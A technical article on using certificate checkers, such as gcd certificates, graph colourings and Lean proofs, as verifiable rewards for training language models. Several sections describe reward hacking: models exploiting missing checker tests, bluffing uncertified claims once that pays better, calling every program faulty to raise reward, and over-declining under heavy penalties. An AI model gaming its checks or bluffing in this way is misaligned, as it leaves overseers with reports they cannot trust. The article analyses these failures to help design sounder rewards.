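# Certificate checkers as reward functions for training models to emit certificates

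## Certificates, checkers and rewards

A certificate, or witness, is data that comes with an answer and lets a simple program, called a checker, confirm that the answer is correct. The checker takes the problem, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects. Programmers have long used checkers to catch bugs in ordinary software. More recently, researchers have used them to train models by reinforcement learning. The model proposes an answer with a certificate, and training makes outputs that the checker accepts more likely. The aim is to produce answers that people can confirm without trusting the model.

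The older use shows why certificates are worth having. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. It is planar if it can be drawn with no edges crossing. In 1991 the software library LEDA added a program to test whether a graph is planar. Two years later a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher of the LEDA project a graph that the program had wrongly classified as non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. They took some days to find the bug. They concluded that a program should not only answer yes or no to such a question but also justify its answer in a form the user can easily check.

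McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, define a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and outputs an answer y together with a witness w. A witness predicate W is a yes-or-no condition on x, y and w such that whenever W(x, y, w) holds, y is a correct answer for x. A checker is a program that computes W.

They add two informal demands, that W be trivial to evaluate and that the step from W(x, y, w) to "y is correct" have a simple proof. The first rules out defining W as "y is correct", which would leave nothing to prove, because evaluating W would then amount to solving the problem again. The second rules out using the full log of a complicated program's run as w. Anyone could confirm that the log is faithful, but to conclude that y is correct they would have to prove the whole program correct.

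One example is deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. A valid colouring certifies a yes. A closed loop with an odd number of edges certifies a no, because colours must alternate around a loop, so its length must be even. With three colours, a colouring still certifies a yes, but no known kind of short certificate covers every no.

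### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers a and b is the largest number that divides both. A certificate for the claim that the gcd equals y is a pair of integers r and s, which may be negative. The checker tests that y is positive, that y divides a and b, and that ra + sb = y.

This is enough because any number d that divides both a and b also divides ra + sb, which equals y, so no common divisor is larger than y. Since y is itself a common divisor, it is the greatest.

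The greatest common divisor of a = 252 and b = 198 is 18, and r = 4, s = −5 certifies it, because 18 divides both numbers and 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. A claim of 9 would pass the divisibility test, but no integers r and s would satisfy the equation, since 252r + 198s is always a multiple of 18. A claim of 36 could satisfy the equation with r = 8, s = −10 but would fail the divisibility test, because 36 does not divide 198. Certificates need not be unique, and r = 15, s = −19 also works for 18.

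The two-line proof doesn't explain why suitable r and s always exist. They do, and a slightly extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds them, but someone who only wants to trust the answer can ignore that. McConnell and colleagues make the same point about much harder problems. LEDA's program for pairing up as many vertices of a graph as possible has 280 lines and relies on a difficult theorem, while its checker has 26 lines and relies on an easy one. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt write in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that only the checker needs careful examination.

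### Soundness, completeness and verifiability

A checker is sound if no certificate makes it accept a wrong answer, or if this happens only with a small stated probability, called the soundness error. It is complete if every correct answer has some certificate that it accepts. The gcd checker is sound and complete, with a soundness error of zero.

A checker that uses random numbers can have a soundness error above zero. McConnell and colleagues describe a test, due to Freivalds, of whether a matrix C is the product of two matrices A and B. Multiplying A by B again would be slow, so the test draws a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv. If C is wrong, the two sides still agree with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent repetitions bring that probability below one in a million, provided whoever supplied C did not know the vectors in advance.

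Verifiability measures how good a particular model is at producing certificates, which neither property does. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability, over a given distribution of problems, that the checker accepts the model's answer and certificate. In the paper, β is a lower bound on the model's verifiability and s is the soundness error, which is unrelated to the coefficient s above.

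Verifiability puts a floor under correctness. Split the accepted outputs into right and wrong ones:

Pr[accepted] = Pr[accepted and correct] + Pr[accepted and wrong] ≤ Pr[correct] + s

The last term is at most s because soundness limits the chance of acceptance to s for each wrong answer, so the average over wrong answers is also at most s. The left-hand side is at least β, so the model is correct with probability at least β − s. For example, a model with verifiability 0.90, trained with a checker whose soundness error is 0.01, is correct with probability at least 0.89.

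β is only a lower bound on the model's accuracy, which can be far higher because the checker also rejects correct answers that come with bad certificates.

Soundness is a property of the checker and holds for every input and every possible output, whichever model produced it, whereas verifiability is a property of a model, averaged over one distribution of problems. A model that certifies nearly all its answers on four-digit numbers may certify none on forty-digit numbers, but the checker is equally sound on both. This makes a certificate useful to someone with a single answer. A high average score doesn't show whether that answer is wrong, but running the checker on it settles the question, up to s.

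When s is above zero and the model is weak, the share of wrong answers among accepted outputs can be as large as s/β, which may be much more than s. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.02, nearly half of the accepted outputs could be wrong. This is quite possible at the start of training, when the checker accepts few outputs, and it is a good reason to prefer checkers with s = 0 or to repeat a random test until s is tiny.

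### Acceptance as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. Given a problem, a language model assigns a probability to every text it could output. The training program samples one or more outputs, gives each a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. It repeats this many times on different problems. Nobody has to write a correct output for the model to copy, but some of the sampled outputs must score well for there to be any success to reinforce.

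For qualities such as helpfulness, developers usually train a second model on human judgements and use its scores as the reward. A verifiable reward comes from an ordinary program instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, lists three advantages of such a program: it takes little compute to run, it returns the same score every time, and its author knows exactly what it computes. A learned scorer is an approximation, and the model in training can find outputs that the scorer overrates.

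*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training in which a verification function replaces the learned scorer. Amit and colleagues had proposed much the same procedure some months earlier for what they call self-proving models. In the simplest version, which *ReSyn* (2026) sets out, every question comes with its own verifier, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. The average reward over a distribution of problems is then the model's verifiability on that distribution, so training that raises the average reward also raises the floor β − s.

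Much of the work called RLVR involves no certificates. In the usual setup, described in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each training question has a stored correct answer, and the verifier compares the model's final answer with it. Checking a certificate differs in several ways, most importantly in that it needs no stored answer, so models can train on problems whose answers are unknown. The gcd checker, for example, can grade an answer for two numbers whose gcd nobody has computed. McConnell and colleagues had noticed the same advantage in software testing, where a tester normally needs inputs with known answers but a certifying program can be tested on every input it receives.

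Requiring a certificate also reduces the reward for guessing. If a model is asked whether a graph has a two-colouring and its reply is compared with an answer key, flipping a coin gets half the available reward on average. If the reply must include a two-colouring or an odd cycle, a coin flip alone gets none. Answer keys also work badly for questions with many correct answers. For example, (4, −5) and (15, −19) both solve 14x + 11y = 1, but the second would be marked wrong if the key listed only the first.

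Using a certificate checker as the reward function narrows the range of tasks, because someone has to devise a form of certificate for each kind of problem, which is not always possible. It also makes the task harder for the model, which has to produce the certificate as well as the answer.

### Lean and its kernel

Writing a new checker for every type of problem would limit this training to small domains. Proof assistants, which are programs that provide a formal language for theorems and proofs and check the proofs mechanically, remove that limit for mathematics because one checker works for every theorem that can be stated in the language. The most important proof assistant here is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's manual.

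A proof in Lean usually consists of tactics, small programs that each change the list of things still to prove, for example by splitting a claim into cases. The tactics build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A small core program, the kernel, then checks whether the term proves the statement. According to Lean's manual, the kernel is minimal and only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. If a faulty tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it. As with LEDA, users need to trust only the small checking program, not the complicated one whose output it checks. For training, a language model can take the place of the complicated program.

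In the vocabulary above, the problem x is a formal statement, the certificate w is a proof, and the answer y is "true", or "false" if the model is allowed to prove the negation instead. The training environment fixes the statement, so the model supplies only the proof. When the kernel accepts the proof, it has established that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean's manual stresses that this is separate from whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which the kernel does not check. Completeness is also weaker than for the gcd. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system of this strength leaves some true statements without a proof, so failure to find a proof never shows that a statement is false.

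*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trains a model directly against Lean. The model writes 32 complete candidate proofs for each theorem, and a candidate earns the success reward only if Lean validates all of it. Serious errors earn a negative reward. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which builds proofs one tactic at a time. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic until the proof is finished, so its reward favours short proofs and is not binary, but Lean still determines when a proof is finished.

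AlphaProof also shows how much it can help when a checker needs no answer key. Its developers used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing around 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations must have been unfaithful, and some of the statements were false. This did little harm, because the system tried to prove or disprove each statement as written, and Lean could check a proof or a disproof without a known answer.

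Other groups use the same checker. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several AI agents that work in Lean 4, the current version, including Aristotle, AxiomProver, Numina-Lean-Agent and Gauss. Gauss produced roughly 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the prize-winning proofs on the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions.

### The checker as specified and the checker as programmed

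Soundness, as defined so far, is a property of the mathematical predicate W. A training run uses a program written to compute W, and it rewards whatever that program accepts.

Even for the gcd, the two-line proof can be valid while the program fails to test the condition that the proof is about. Suppose the program stores every number in eight bits, so that results wrap around to 0 after 255. For a = 15 and b = 45, the checker then accepts r = 239, s = 0 as a certificate that the gcd is 1. The product 239 × 15 is 3585, which is 14 × 256 + 1, so the program stores it as 1, and 1 divides both numbers. The true gcd is 15. The same error can occur in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for every odd a, unless the checker detects the overflow.

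Experts make such mistakes too. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) reports one in a published checker for LEDA's pairing problem, which is to choose as many edges as possible with no two sharing a vertex. The certificate is a numbering of the vertices, from which a simple sum gives an upper limit on how many edges can be chosen. A valid choice that reaches this limit must be the largest possible. The published program checked the numbering and the sum, but not whether any chosen edges shared a vertex. Given a triangle with every corner numbered 1, it would calculate a limit of 3 and accept all three edges, although the right answer is a single edge. An algorithm that only outputs proper pairings would never trigger this error. Reinforcement learning could, because it samples odd outputs as well as sensible ones and reinforces any that the checker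 accepts.

Alkassar and colleagues separate three things to prove about a checker: that the program accepts exactly when its stated condition holds, that the condition implies a correct answer, and that the lists and arrays in the computer's memory faithfully represent the mathematical objects. The gcd proof covers only the second. Lean's manual similarly lists the soundness of Lean's logic and the kernel's implementation of that logic as two separate assumptions, which remain even after its strictest checking procedure.

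A checker also needs its own untouched copy of the input, as McConnell and colleagues warn. For example, a sorting checker that only tests whether the output list is in order will accept an ordered list of entirely different numbers.

For these reasons, a rising reward is mainly evidence that the model is getting better at passing the checker, and only secondarily that it is getting better at the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which reports training a model to write code with machine-checked proofs, treats its reward curve as a measure of how well the model had optimised against the verification pipeline. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out conditions under which an imperfect verifier makes reward rise while correctness falls.

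## Writing the reward function

The reward function is the program that turns the model's text into a number for training. With a certificate checker, the program takes the statement from the training environment, extracts and parses the answer and certificate from the model's text, and runs the checker's tests within time and memory limits. Any of these steps can cause a false accept, where the program accepts an output that does not establish the statement, or a false reject, where it rejects an output that does. A false reject slows learning by withholding reward from a good output. A false accept is usually worse, because training makes the rewarded behavior more common.

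### From text to number

The environment should supply the checker's copy of the statement, since a model that supplied it could substitute an easier one. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses existing models, without further training, to search for Lean proofs. Its final check compares the finished file with the original statement and rejects added assumptions. The original statement can still be wrong. The system disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because that version lacked a hypothesis. A reward function that accepted only proofs would have returned zero on every attempt at this problem, without showing why. Accepting disproofs as well is an easy way to find faulty statements.

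Next, the program has to find the answer in the model's output, which usually starts with reasoning and may include several candidates. If the program searches the whole text for anything that passes, training favours outputs that list many candidates, and a reader cannot tell which one is the answer. Accepting only outputs with exactly one marked answer avoids this, but it rejects an output that states a valid answer twice. Checking only the last marked answer is a reasonable compromise.

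Strict formats cause the most trouble at the start of training. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to refute false conjectures, each made by removing one hypothesis from a theorem. A counterexample is an object that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion, and the model writes it as one line of Python. Before training, 55% of the model's outputs had no marked answer, so the checker rejected them whatever they contained. After supervised training on examples, almost every output had the right format. Some reward functions also include a small bonus for correct format, a kind of partial credit.

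For the greatest common divisor, the parser only has to read three whole numbers. A strict parser would reject a valid certificate if the model typed a printer's minus sign instead of a hyphen, so the program should convert the minus sign to a hyphen. Such repairs are safe only when the text has a single possible reading. It would be unsafe to repair "1,000", which could be one number or a list of two. Zouak and colleagues are more permissive and run the model's line as Python code in a separate process. This lets the model describe matrices and functions compactly, but it also lets the model submit code that computes a certificate instead of the certificate itself, such as a call to Python's gcd function in the gcd task. Running the model's code also gives the model more ways to interfere with the checker.

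The tests need exact arithmetic. McConnell and colleagues mention commercial optimisation programs that return wrong answers because of rounding errors, and a checker can fail in the same way. For example, a = 10¹⁷ + 1 and b = 10¹⁷ + 3 are both odd and differ by 2, so their gcd is 1. A model could claim that the gcd is 2, with r = −1 and s = 1, since b − a = 2. If the checker tests divisibility by dividing in floating-point arithmetic and seeing whether the result is whole, it will accept the claim, because rounding removes the fractional part of numbers this large. Whole-number arithmetic of unlimited length, which is built into Python, avoids this error.

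Because certificates can be any length, the checker needs limits on time and memory, but these can make it reject valid certificates for being long. Some limits still leave every correct answer with an acceptable certificate. For positive a and b with gcd y, for example, there are always suitable r and s no larger in absolute value than b/y and a/y, so the checker can reject longer numbers. Zouak and colleagues stop each check after eight seconds, and the slowest check in their test of known counterexamples took a third of a second. Limits are harder to set for Lean proofs, because a valid proof can take a long time to check and nobody knows in advance how long the shortest one is. A timeout then prevents the model from earning a reward on some problems and trains it to favour proofs that check quickly.

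A time limit also makes the reward depend on how busy the machine is. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge programs written for coding competitions. They gave zero reward to attempts that exceeded their length limit, but left attempts that exceeded their time limit out of the training update. Excluding the timeouts avoids punishing the model for a slow machine, but then nothing discourages outputs that stall.

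The simplest reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for everything else, including a crash. Whatever values are chosen, a sample of the decisions is worth reading by hand. Zouak and colleagues had a language model write a separate checker for each conjecture, and one of the researchers independently judged 177 decisions. Of 101 accepted counterexamples, 2 were invalid, and of 76 rejected ones, 2 were valid. These counts give only a rough estimate of the error rates, because there was a single judge and the sample was small.

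### When the checker omits a test

The gcd checker tests that y is positive, that y divides a and b, and that ra + sb = y. For a = 12 and b = 18, the correct output is y = 6 with r = −1 and s = 1, because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Only y = 6 can pass all three tests. The table shows what happens when each test is left out.

| Missing test | Wrong answers that pass | Behaviour that earns full reward |
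|---|---|---|
| y divides a and b | 30 = 12 + 18; 12 = 1 × 12 + 0 × 18 | Copying the first number, with r = 1 and s = 0 |
| ra + sb = y | 1, 2 and 3, with any r and s | Always answering 1 |
| y is positive | −6 = 1 × 12 − 1 × 18 | Giving the answer with either sign |

Copying the first number earns the same reward as finding the gcd and is much easier. Suppose the model finds valid r and s in one attempt out of ten. Copying works on every pair of positive numbers, so once the model has tried it, training will strongly favour it. If the checker doesn't test the equation, always answering 1 is just as reliable. About 61% of pairs of large random numbers have a gcd of 1, so the reward would reach 100% while accuracy stayed at 61%. Omitting the sign test does less harm. Finding −6 takes the same work as finding 6, so training won't favour either sign, and the model will probably keep whichever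 it started with.

An answer of 0 satisfies the equation, since 3 × 12 − 2 × 18 = 0, and a program that then computes the remainder of 12 divided by 0 will crash. The sign test should therefore come first.

Published rewards have such gaps too. Zouak and colleagues tried two rewards. The simpler one gives full credit if the conclusion fails for the proposed object, even if the object violates one of the remaining hypotheses and so is not a counterexample. In the final evaluation, which did test the hypotheses, about 50% of the outputs of the model trained with this reward were valid. Another 9% falsified the conclusion but violated a hypothesis, compared with 6% before reinforcement learning. That share was 11% with the other reward, which gave some credit for satisfied hypotheses, so it is unclear whether the gap did any damage here.

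### When both answers have certificates

The two-colouring task needs a separate test for each kind of answer. A colouring must cover every vertex and give the two ends of every edge different colours. An odd loop, written as a list of vertices, must return to its starting point after an odd number of steps, each along an edge of the graph.

Here too, each missing check gives the model a different shortcut. If the checker doesn't confirm that the edges exist, the model can write the loop 1–2–3–1 for any graph with three or more vertices and always answer no. If it doesn't check that the loop has an odd number of edges, the model can go along one edge and back. If it doesn't require a colour for every vertex, an empty list may pass as a certificate for yes. However, the checker doesn't need to test whether the loop visits a vertex twice. An odd loop that does so still rules out a two-colouring,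 so the test would only add false rejects.

With a sound checker, a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise gives the model no incentive to choose the wrong answer, even if odd loops are much harder to find than colourings. Only one answer can have a valid certificate for any given graph, so the wrong answer always earns 0 and the right answer earns 1 whenever the model finds the certificate.

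Proofs and disproofs in Lean work the same way, except that some statements have neither. Satisfiability is another example. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Such a setting certifies a yes, and a step-by-step refutation certifies a no. But for some formulas every refutation of the standard kind is exponentially longer than the formula, so under any practical length limit only a yes is guaranteed to have a certificate.

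### When only one answer has a certificate

A failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no single input proves that a program is correct. The model must still output an answer for correct programs, such as "correct", "no counterexample exists" or "I cannot find one", and the reward designer has to decide how to score these answers.

One option is to give no reward when the model declines to produce a certificate. The effect then depends on the reward for a failed attempt. Zouak and colleagues let their model reply NONE when it had no counterexample. All their training conjectures were false, so NONE was never the right reply in training, but it was the right reply to the 347 true theorems they also tested the model on. The untrained model recognised 27% of these as true, and after supervised training on counterexamples it recognised none. They then continued with reinforcement learning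 under two different rewards. The simpler one gave 0 for both NONE and a wrong counterexample. The more detailed one favoured wrong counterexamples over NONE, giving at least 0.10 for any that was readable and −0.20 for NONE.

Both rewards produced models that refuted nearly half of the false conjectures. The model trained with the simpler reward was right on 66% of the true theorems, compared with 33% for the model trained with the detailed reward. It also gave up on 10% of the false conjectures, compared with 2%. Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit that the detailed reward gave for satisfied hypotheses. But that reward also penalised NONE, and their runs don't separate the two effects.

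Giving uncertified answers no reward also means that NONE and a bad counterexample score the same on a true theorem, so training never reinforces NONE, the right reply. If the answers to the training problems are known, the environment can check uncertified answers against them and reward the correct ones, but this loses the advantage of not needing an answer key. It also lets the model gain reward by guessing again. Deng and colleagues first rewarded their model only for the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by calling every program faulty. Its tool calls to test the programs fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one, and its accuracy on separate problems, which presumably had a different share of faulty programs, stayed between 56% and 58% even as the reward rose.

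Deng and colleagues then required a counterexample. A correct verdict of "faulty" now earned only 0.05 alone, an input that made the program fail earned another 0.75, and smaller steps earned the remaining 0.2. A verdict of "correct" still earned 1 if it matched the official tests. On average, calling every program faulty without evidence would earn 0.04 and calling every program correct would earn 0.15, both much less than finding real bugs would earn. The model found a failing input for 41% of faulty programs before training and 63% after.

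They also tried a penalty of 0.5 for calling a faulty program correct. On hard problems, the share of "correct" verdicts that were right rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the model recognised fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

### Paying for an uncertified claim

An environment without labels can still give a fixed reward for an uncertified claim, whether or not the claim is true. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this teaches a model to bluff, which is their term for making the claim falsely. Let b be the reward for the uncertified claim, r the reward for an accepted certificate (not the coefficient r in the gcd example), and p the chance that the checker accepts a certificate the model attempts. On a faulty program, saying "correct" earns b for certain, while claiming a bug and giving an input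 earns pr on average.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group of n outputs contains k bluffs and n − k honest attempts. The expected average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n, and a bluff differs from it by

b − (kb + (n − k)pr)/n = ((n − k)/n)(b − pr).

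So in any mixed group, honest attempts score above average when pr is greater than b, and honesty should then survive. When b is greater than pr, bluffs score above average instead.

Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiment used logic puzzles. The model received some facts, some rules and a goal, and had to say whether the goal followed. The certificate for yes is a proof, and the certificate for no is a complete list of everything that follows from the facts and rules. They gave a reward of b = 0.6 for a yes without a valid proof, to imitate tasks such as code where one answer cannot have a certificate. They measured honesty as how often the model said no when the correct answer was no.

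Their starting model, with 3 billion parameters, had p = 0.77, which puts the threshold at r = 0.78. With r = 0.62, honesty fell from 99% to 0% within 100 training steps in both random seeds. With r = 0.83, honesty ended at 94% in one seed and 96% in the other. They tested seven combinations of model and task, including two models judging Python functions, and honesty ended above 20% in every run with pr/b above 1.

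Slightly below the threshold, honesty may or may not recover, because p changes during training. As long as the model still attempts certificates, the checker's feedback improves them, and honesty recovers if pr passes b before the model stops attempting them. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the starting model's success rate as the probability. The average reward was the same at first, but better certificates did not increase it. At pr/b = 0.95, the model lost much of its honesty in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four runs with random rewards, honesty ended at 1% or less.

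Setting r very high causes the opposite error. At pr/b = 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. This happens because an update on one program also shifts the verdict on others, so a strong push towards "faulty" on faulty programs spills over to correct ones. At a ratio of 2 there was little overall change. The same spillover works in reverse early in training. At a ratio of 1.25, one of the code models stopped reporting bugs almost entirely and had recovered to only 39% when training ended.

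Bottman and Oblomkov also included "I don't know" in their reward function, on school mathematics problems with stored answers. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining if p − (1 − p)λ is positive, where p is the probability of a right answer. For their model, p was 0.70, so the threshold for λ was 2.34. When λ was a quarter of the threshold, the model declined to answer 1–3% of test problems. When λ was four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A heavy penalty meant to stop guessing on hard problems can therefore also stop the model from answering easy ones.

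These experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters and mostly one run per setting. For code, they show only that the threshold is between 0.95 and 2. The calculation also assumes a version of GRPO that does not rescale rewards by their spread within each group. Bottman and Oblomkov expect the common version, which does rescale, to have a different threshold, but they did not train with it. Comparing b with pr is still useful because p is easy to measure before training.

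When both yes and no answers can be certified, it is better to give uncertified claims no reward. On the same puzzles, a reward of 1 for either kind of valid certificate and 0 for everything else kept the model 90–99.5% honest throughout. Giving both kinds of uncertified claim the same reward would also be safe in principle, because the model can gain by bluffing an answer only if that answer gets a higher reward than the other when neither is certified.

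### Counterexamples checked in Lean

The closest earlier reward that Bottman and Oblomkov know of is in *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). It requires a counterexample for every problem, and Lean checks it. To make a problem, Li and colleagues start with a theorem that every x with properties H₁ and H₂ also has property C, then remove H₁. The resulting conjecture is often false, and the model has to prove in Lean that some x has H₂ but lacks C. They made about 575,000 problems this way. Some of the conjectures are still true because H₁ was unnecessary. These have no valid certificate, so they waste computing time but cause no false accepts.

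Li and colleagues trained one model to propose a counterexample and another to write the Lean proof. An accepted proof earns a reward of 0.8. Any real counterexample must lack H₁, so a proof that some object lacks H₁ earns the remaining 0.2 as partial credit. They used repeated rounds of supervised training on both models' successful outputs, weighted by these rewards, and added a variant of GRPO to keep the proofs from becoming too short or too long. With one attempt per problem, the trained system solved 222 of 1,058 problems based on textbook counterexamples, and the best existing model they tested solved 127.

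The target statement is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues thank a reader for pointing out an error in theirs. One easy mistake would be to write "if x has H₂, then x lacks C" in place of "x has H₂ and lacks C". Any x without H₂ satisfies the first version, so the model could earn full reward with an irrelevant object.

Even the correct target says only that some counterexample exists, so the proof may use a different object from the one proposed. Li and colleagues report that their proof-writing model often did not use the proposal. When such a proof succeeds, Lean correctly accepts it, but the first model earns a reward for a counterexample that may be wrong. The environment could prevent this by inserting the proposed object into the statement before the proof is attempted. Every proposal would then have to be a valid Lean expression of the right type, which would bring back some false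 rejects.

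## Giving the model its first valid certificates

A model can't learn from even a well-written reward function if the checker always rejects its outputs, because there is no success to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* describes a run with an exact checker in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Every attempt scored 0 because the task was too hard for the model, not because the program had a bug, so no update had any effect.

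A model is unlikely to find its first certificate by luck. Suppose a and b are both close to 5,000 and their gcd is 1. Even if the model correctly answers 1 and keeps r and s within the size limits given earlier, it has about 100 million pairs to choose from. Only two satisfy the equation, so random guessing would succeed about once in 50 million attempts.

Changing the training algorithm doesn't solve this. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four algorithms, including GRPO, in which a problem contributes nothing to the update when no attempt at it is correct. These algorithms compare each reward with an average, so when every reward is 0, there is no difference to learn from.

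Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested methods designed for rare rewards. Their model, with 1.5 billion parameters, received a list of the edges in a star-shaped graph and had to write the path from the centre to a given tip. With ten branches of length ten, it never found the path. Its success rate stayed at zero with all four methods, a variant of GRPO and three more elaborate ones. One method scores each step of an attempt by how much it raises the chance of success, but when no attempt succeeds, every step scores 0. All four methods worked on a small graph with three branches of length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

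Prakash and Buvanesh got training started on the large graph by mixing in easier ones. They deliberately left out the other common remedy, a warm start, which is supervised training on valid certificates before reinforcement learning begins. The warm start only has to make the model succeed occasionally. With a pass rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight attempts, this is 83% at a pass rate of 20%, but less than 1% at a pass rate of 0.1%.

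### Transcript Learning

Amit and colleagues call their warm start Transcript Learning. In their general setting, the checker can send the model questions over several rounds, and the transcript records the answer, the questions and the replies. The gcd checker sends no questions, so the transcript is just y, r and s. The method assumes that for each training problem, some program, called the generator, can supply a transcript that the checker accepts.

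A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a digit or a sign. Let α₁, α₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens of a transcript t, each given the problem x and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole transcript, P(t | x), is their product. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a problem x and get an accepted transcript t* from the generator.
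2. Compute the probability αᵢ that the model assigns to each token of t*.
3. Compute the gradient ∇log αᵢ for each token. This is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises log αᵢ fastest.
4. Add up these gradients, multiply the sum by P(t* | x) and by a small learning rate, and add the result to the parameters.

Amit and colleagues prove that these updates climb a quantity they call agreement, which is the probability that the model writes exactly the generator's transcript:

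A = E[P(t* | x)]

Here E is the average over problems and over the generator's transcripts. Calculus gives ∇P = P∇log P for any positive P, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

∇A = E[P(t* | x)(∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + …)].

The expression inside the brackets is the update in step 4 without the learning rate. The average update points along the gradient of A, though a single update can point in a bad direction.

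Agreement is a lower bound on verifiability, because the checker accepts every transcript from the generator and therefore any output that matches one. The bound can be loose. For example, both r = 4, s = −5 and r = 15, s = −19 certify that the gcd of 252 and 198 is 18. If the generator always supplies the first pair and the model writes each pair half the time, the model's verifiability on this problem is 1 but its agreement is 1/2.

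Step 4 is weak in practice because P(t* | x) is tiny at first. In the gcd experiment described below, a transcript has at least nine tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 210. A model that gave every token the same probability would write a particular nine-token transcript about once in 10²¹ attempts, and the first updates would shrink by the same factor. Ordinary supervised training instead raises the average of log P(t* | x), which removes this factor from the updates. Amit and colleagues built their experiment on nanoGPT, a small training program that uses this log objective by default.

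Training on the logarithm still raises a lower bound on verifiability. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

verifiability ≥ A ≥ exp(E[log P(t* | x)]).

For example, if log P(t* | x) averages −0.1 on new problems, the checker will accept at least 90% of the model's sampled outputs on average.

### The convergence theorem

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning, in the form with four steps, reaches high verifiability if several assumptions hold:

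- A is a differentiable and concave function of the parameters. Concave means that the graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so there are no lesser peaks to get stuck on.
- Some setting of the parameters, within a distance B of the starting point, has agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- No gradient ∇log αᵢ is longer than L.
- The model writes at most C tokens per transcript.

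The training program makes N updates with learning rate B/(CL√N) and returns the average of the parameters over the run. If

N ≥ 4C²B²L²/ε²,

the expected verifiability of the result is at least 1 − ε.

The proof applies a standard theorem about climbing a concave function with noisy gradients. Before multiplication by the learning rate, no update is longer than CL, because it adds at most C gradients and multiplies them by a probability. The theorem then implies that the expected agreement is at most BCL/√N below that of the best parameters. The condition on N makes this gap at most ε/2, and the best parameters have an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2. Under this bound, doubling the length of the certificates quadruples the required number of updates, which is a reason to prefer short certificates.

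Concavity is unrealistic for transformers, the neural networks used in language models. It cannot hold over all parameter values unless A is constant, because any other concave function falls without limit in some direction, and A is a probability, so it cannot fall below 0. At best, the assumption holds in a limited region that the updates never leave. The theorem therefore helps explain why the method can work, but it doesn't predict how long a real training run will take.

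### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

The second method of Amit and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, does not need a generator. The training program draws a problem x, samples an output t from the model and runs the checker. If the checker rejects t, the parameters stay the same. If it accepts t, the program computes ∇log αᵢ for each token of t, sums these gradients, multiplies the sum by the learning rate and adds the result to the parameters.

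On average, this update follows the gradient of verifiability itself. To see why, let Acc(x, t) be 1 if the checker accepts t and 0 otherwise. Verifiability is the total probability of the accepted outputs, averaged over problems:

V = Eₓ[Σₜ Acc(x, t) P(t | x)]

The checker runs for a limited time, so it can read and accept only finitely many different outputs. The gradient of this finite sum is the sum of the gradients. Changing the model's parameters changes P(t | x) but not the checker's decision about a given output, so Acc acts as a constant. Using ∇P = P∇log P again,

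∇V = Eₓ[Σₜ P(t | x) Acc(x, t) ∇log P(t | x)].

Summing over outputs weighted by P(t | x) is the same as averaging over outputs sampled from the model. The right-hand side is therefore the average of Acc(x, t) ∇log P(t | x) over sampled problems and outputs. This is the update described above, so the update is an unbiased estimate of ∇V. The derivation doesn't use a gradient of the checker, so the checker can be any program that accepts or rejects.

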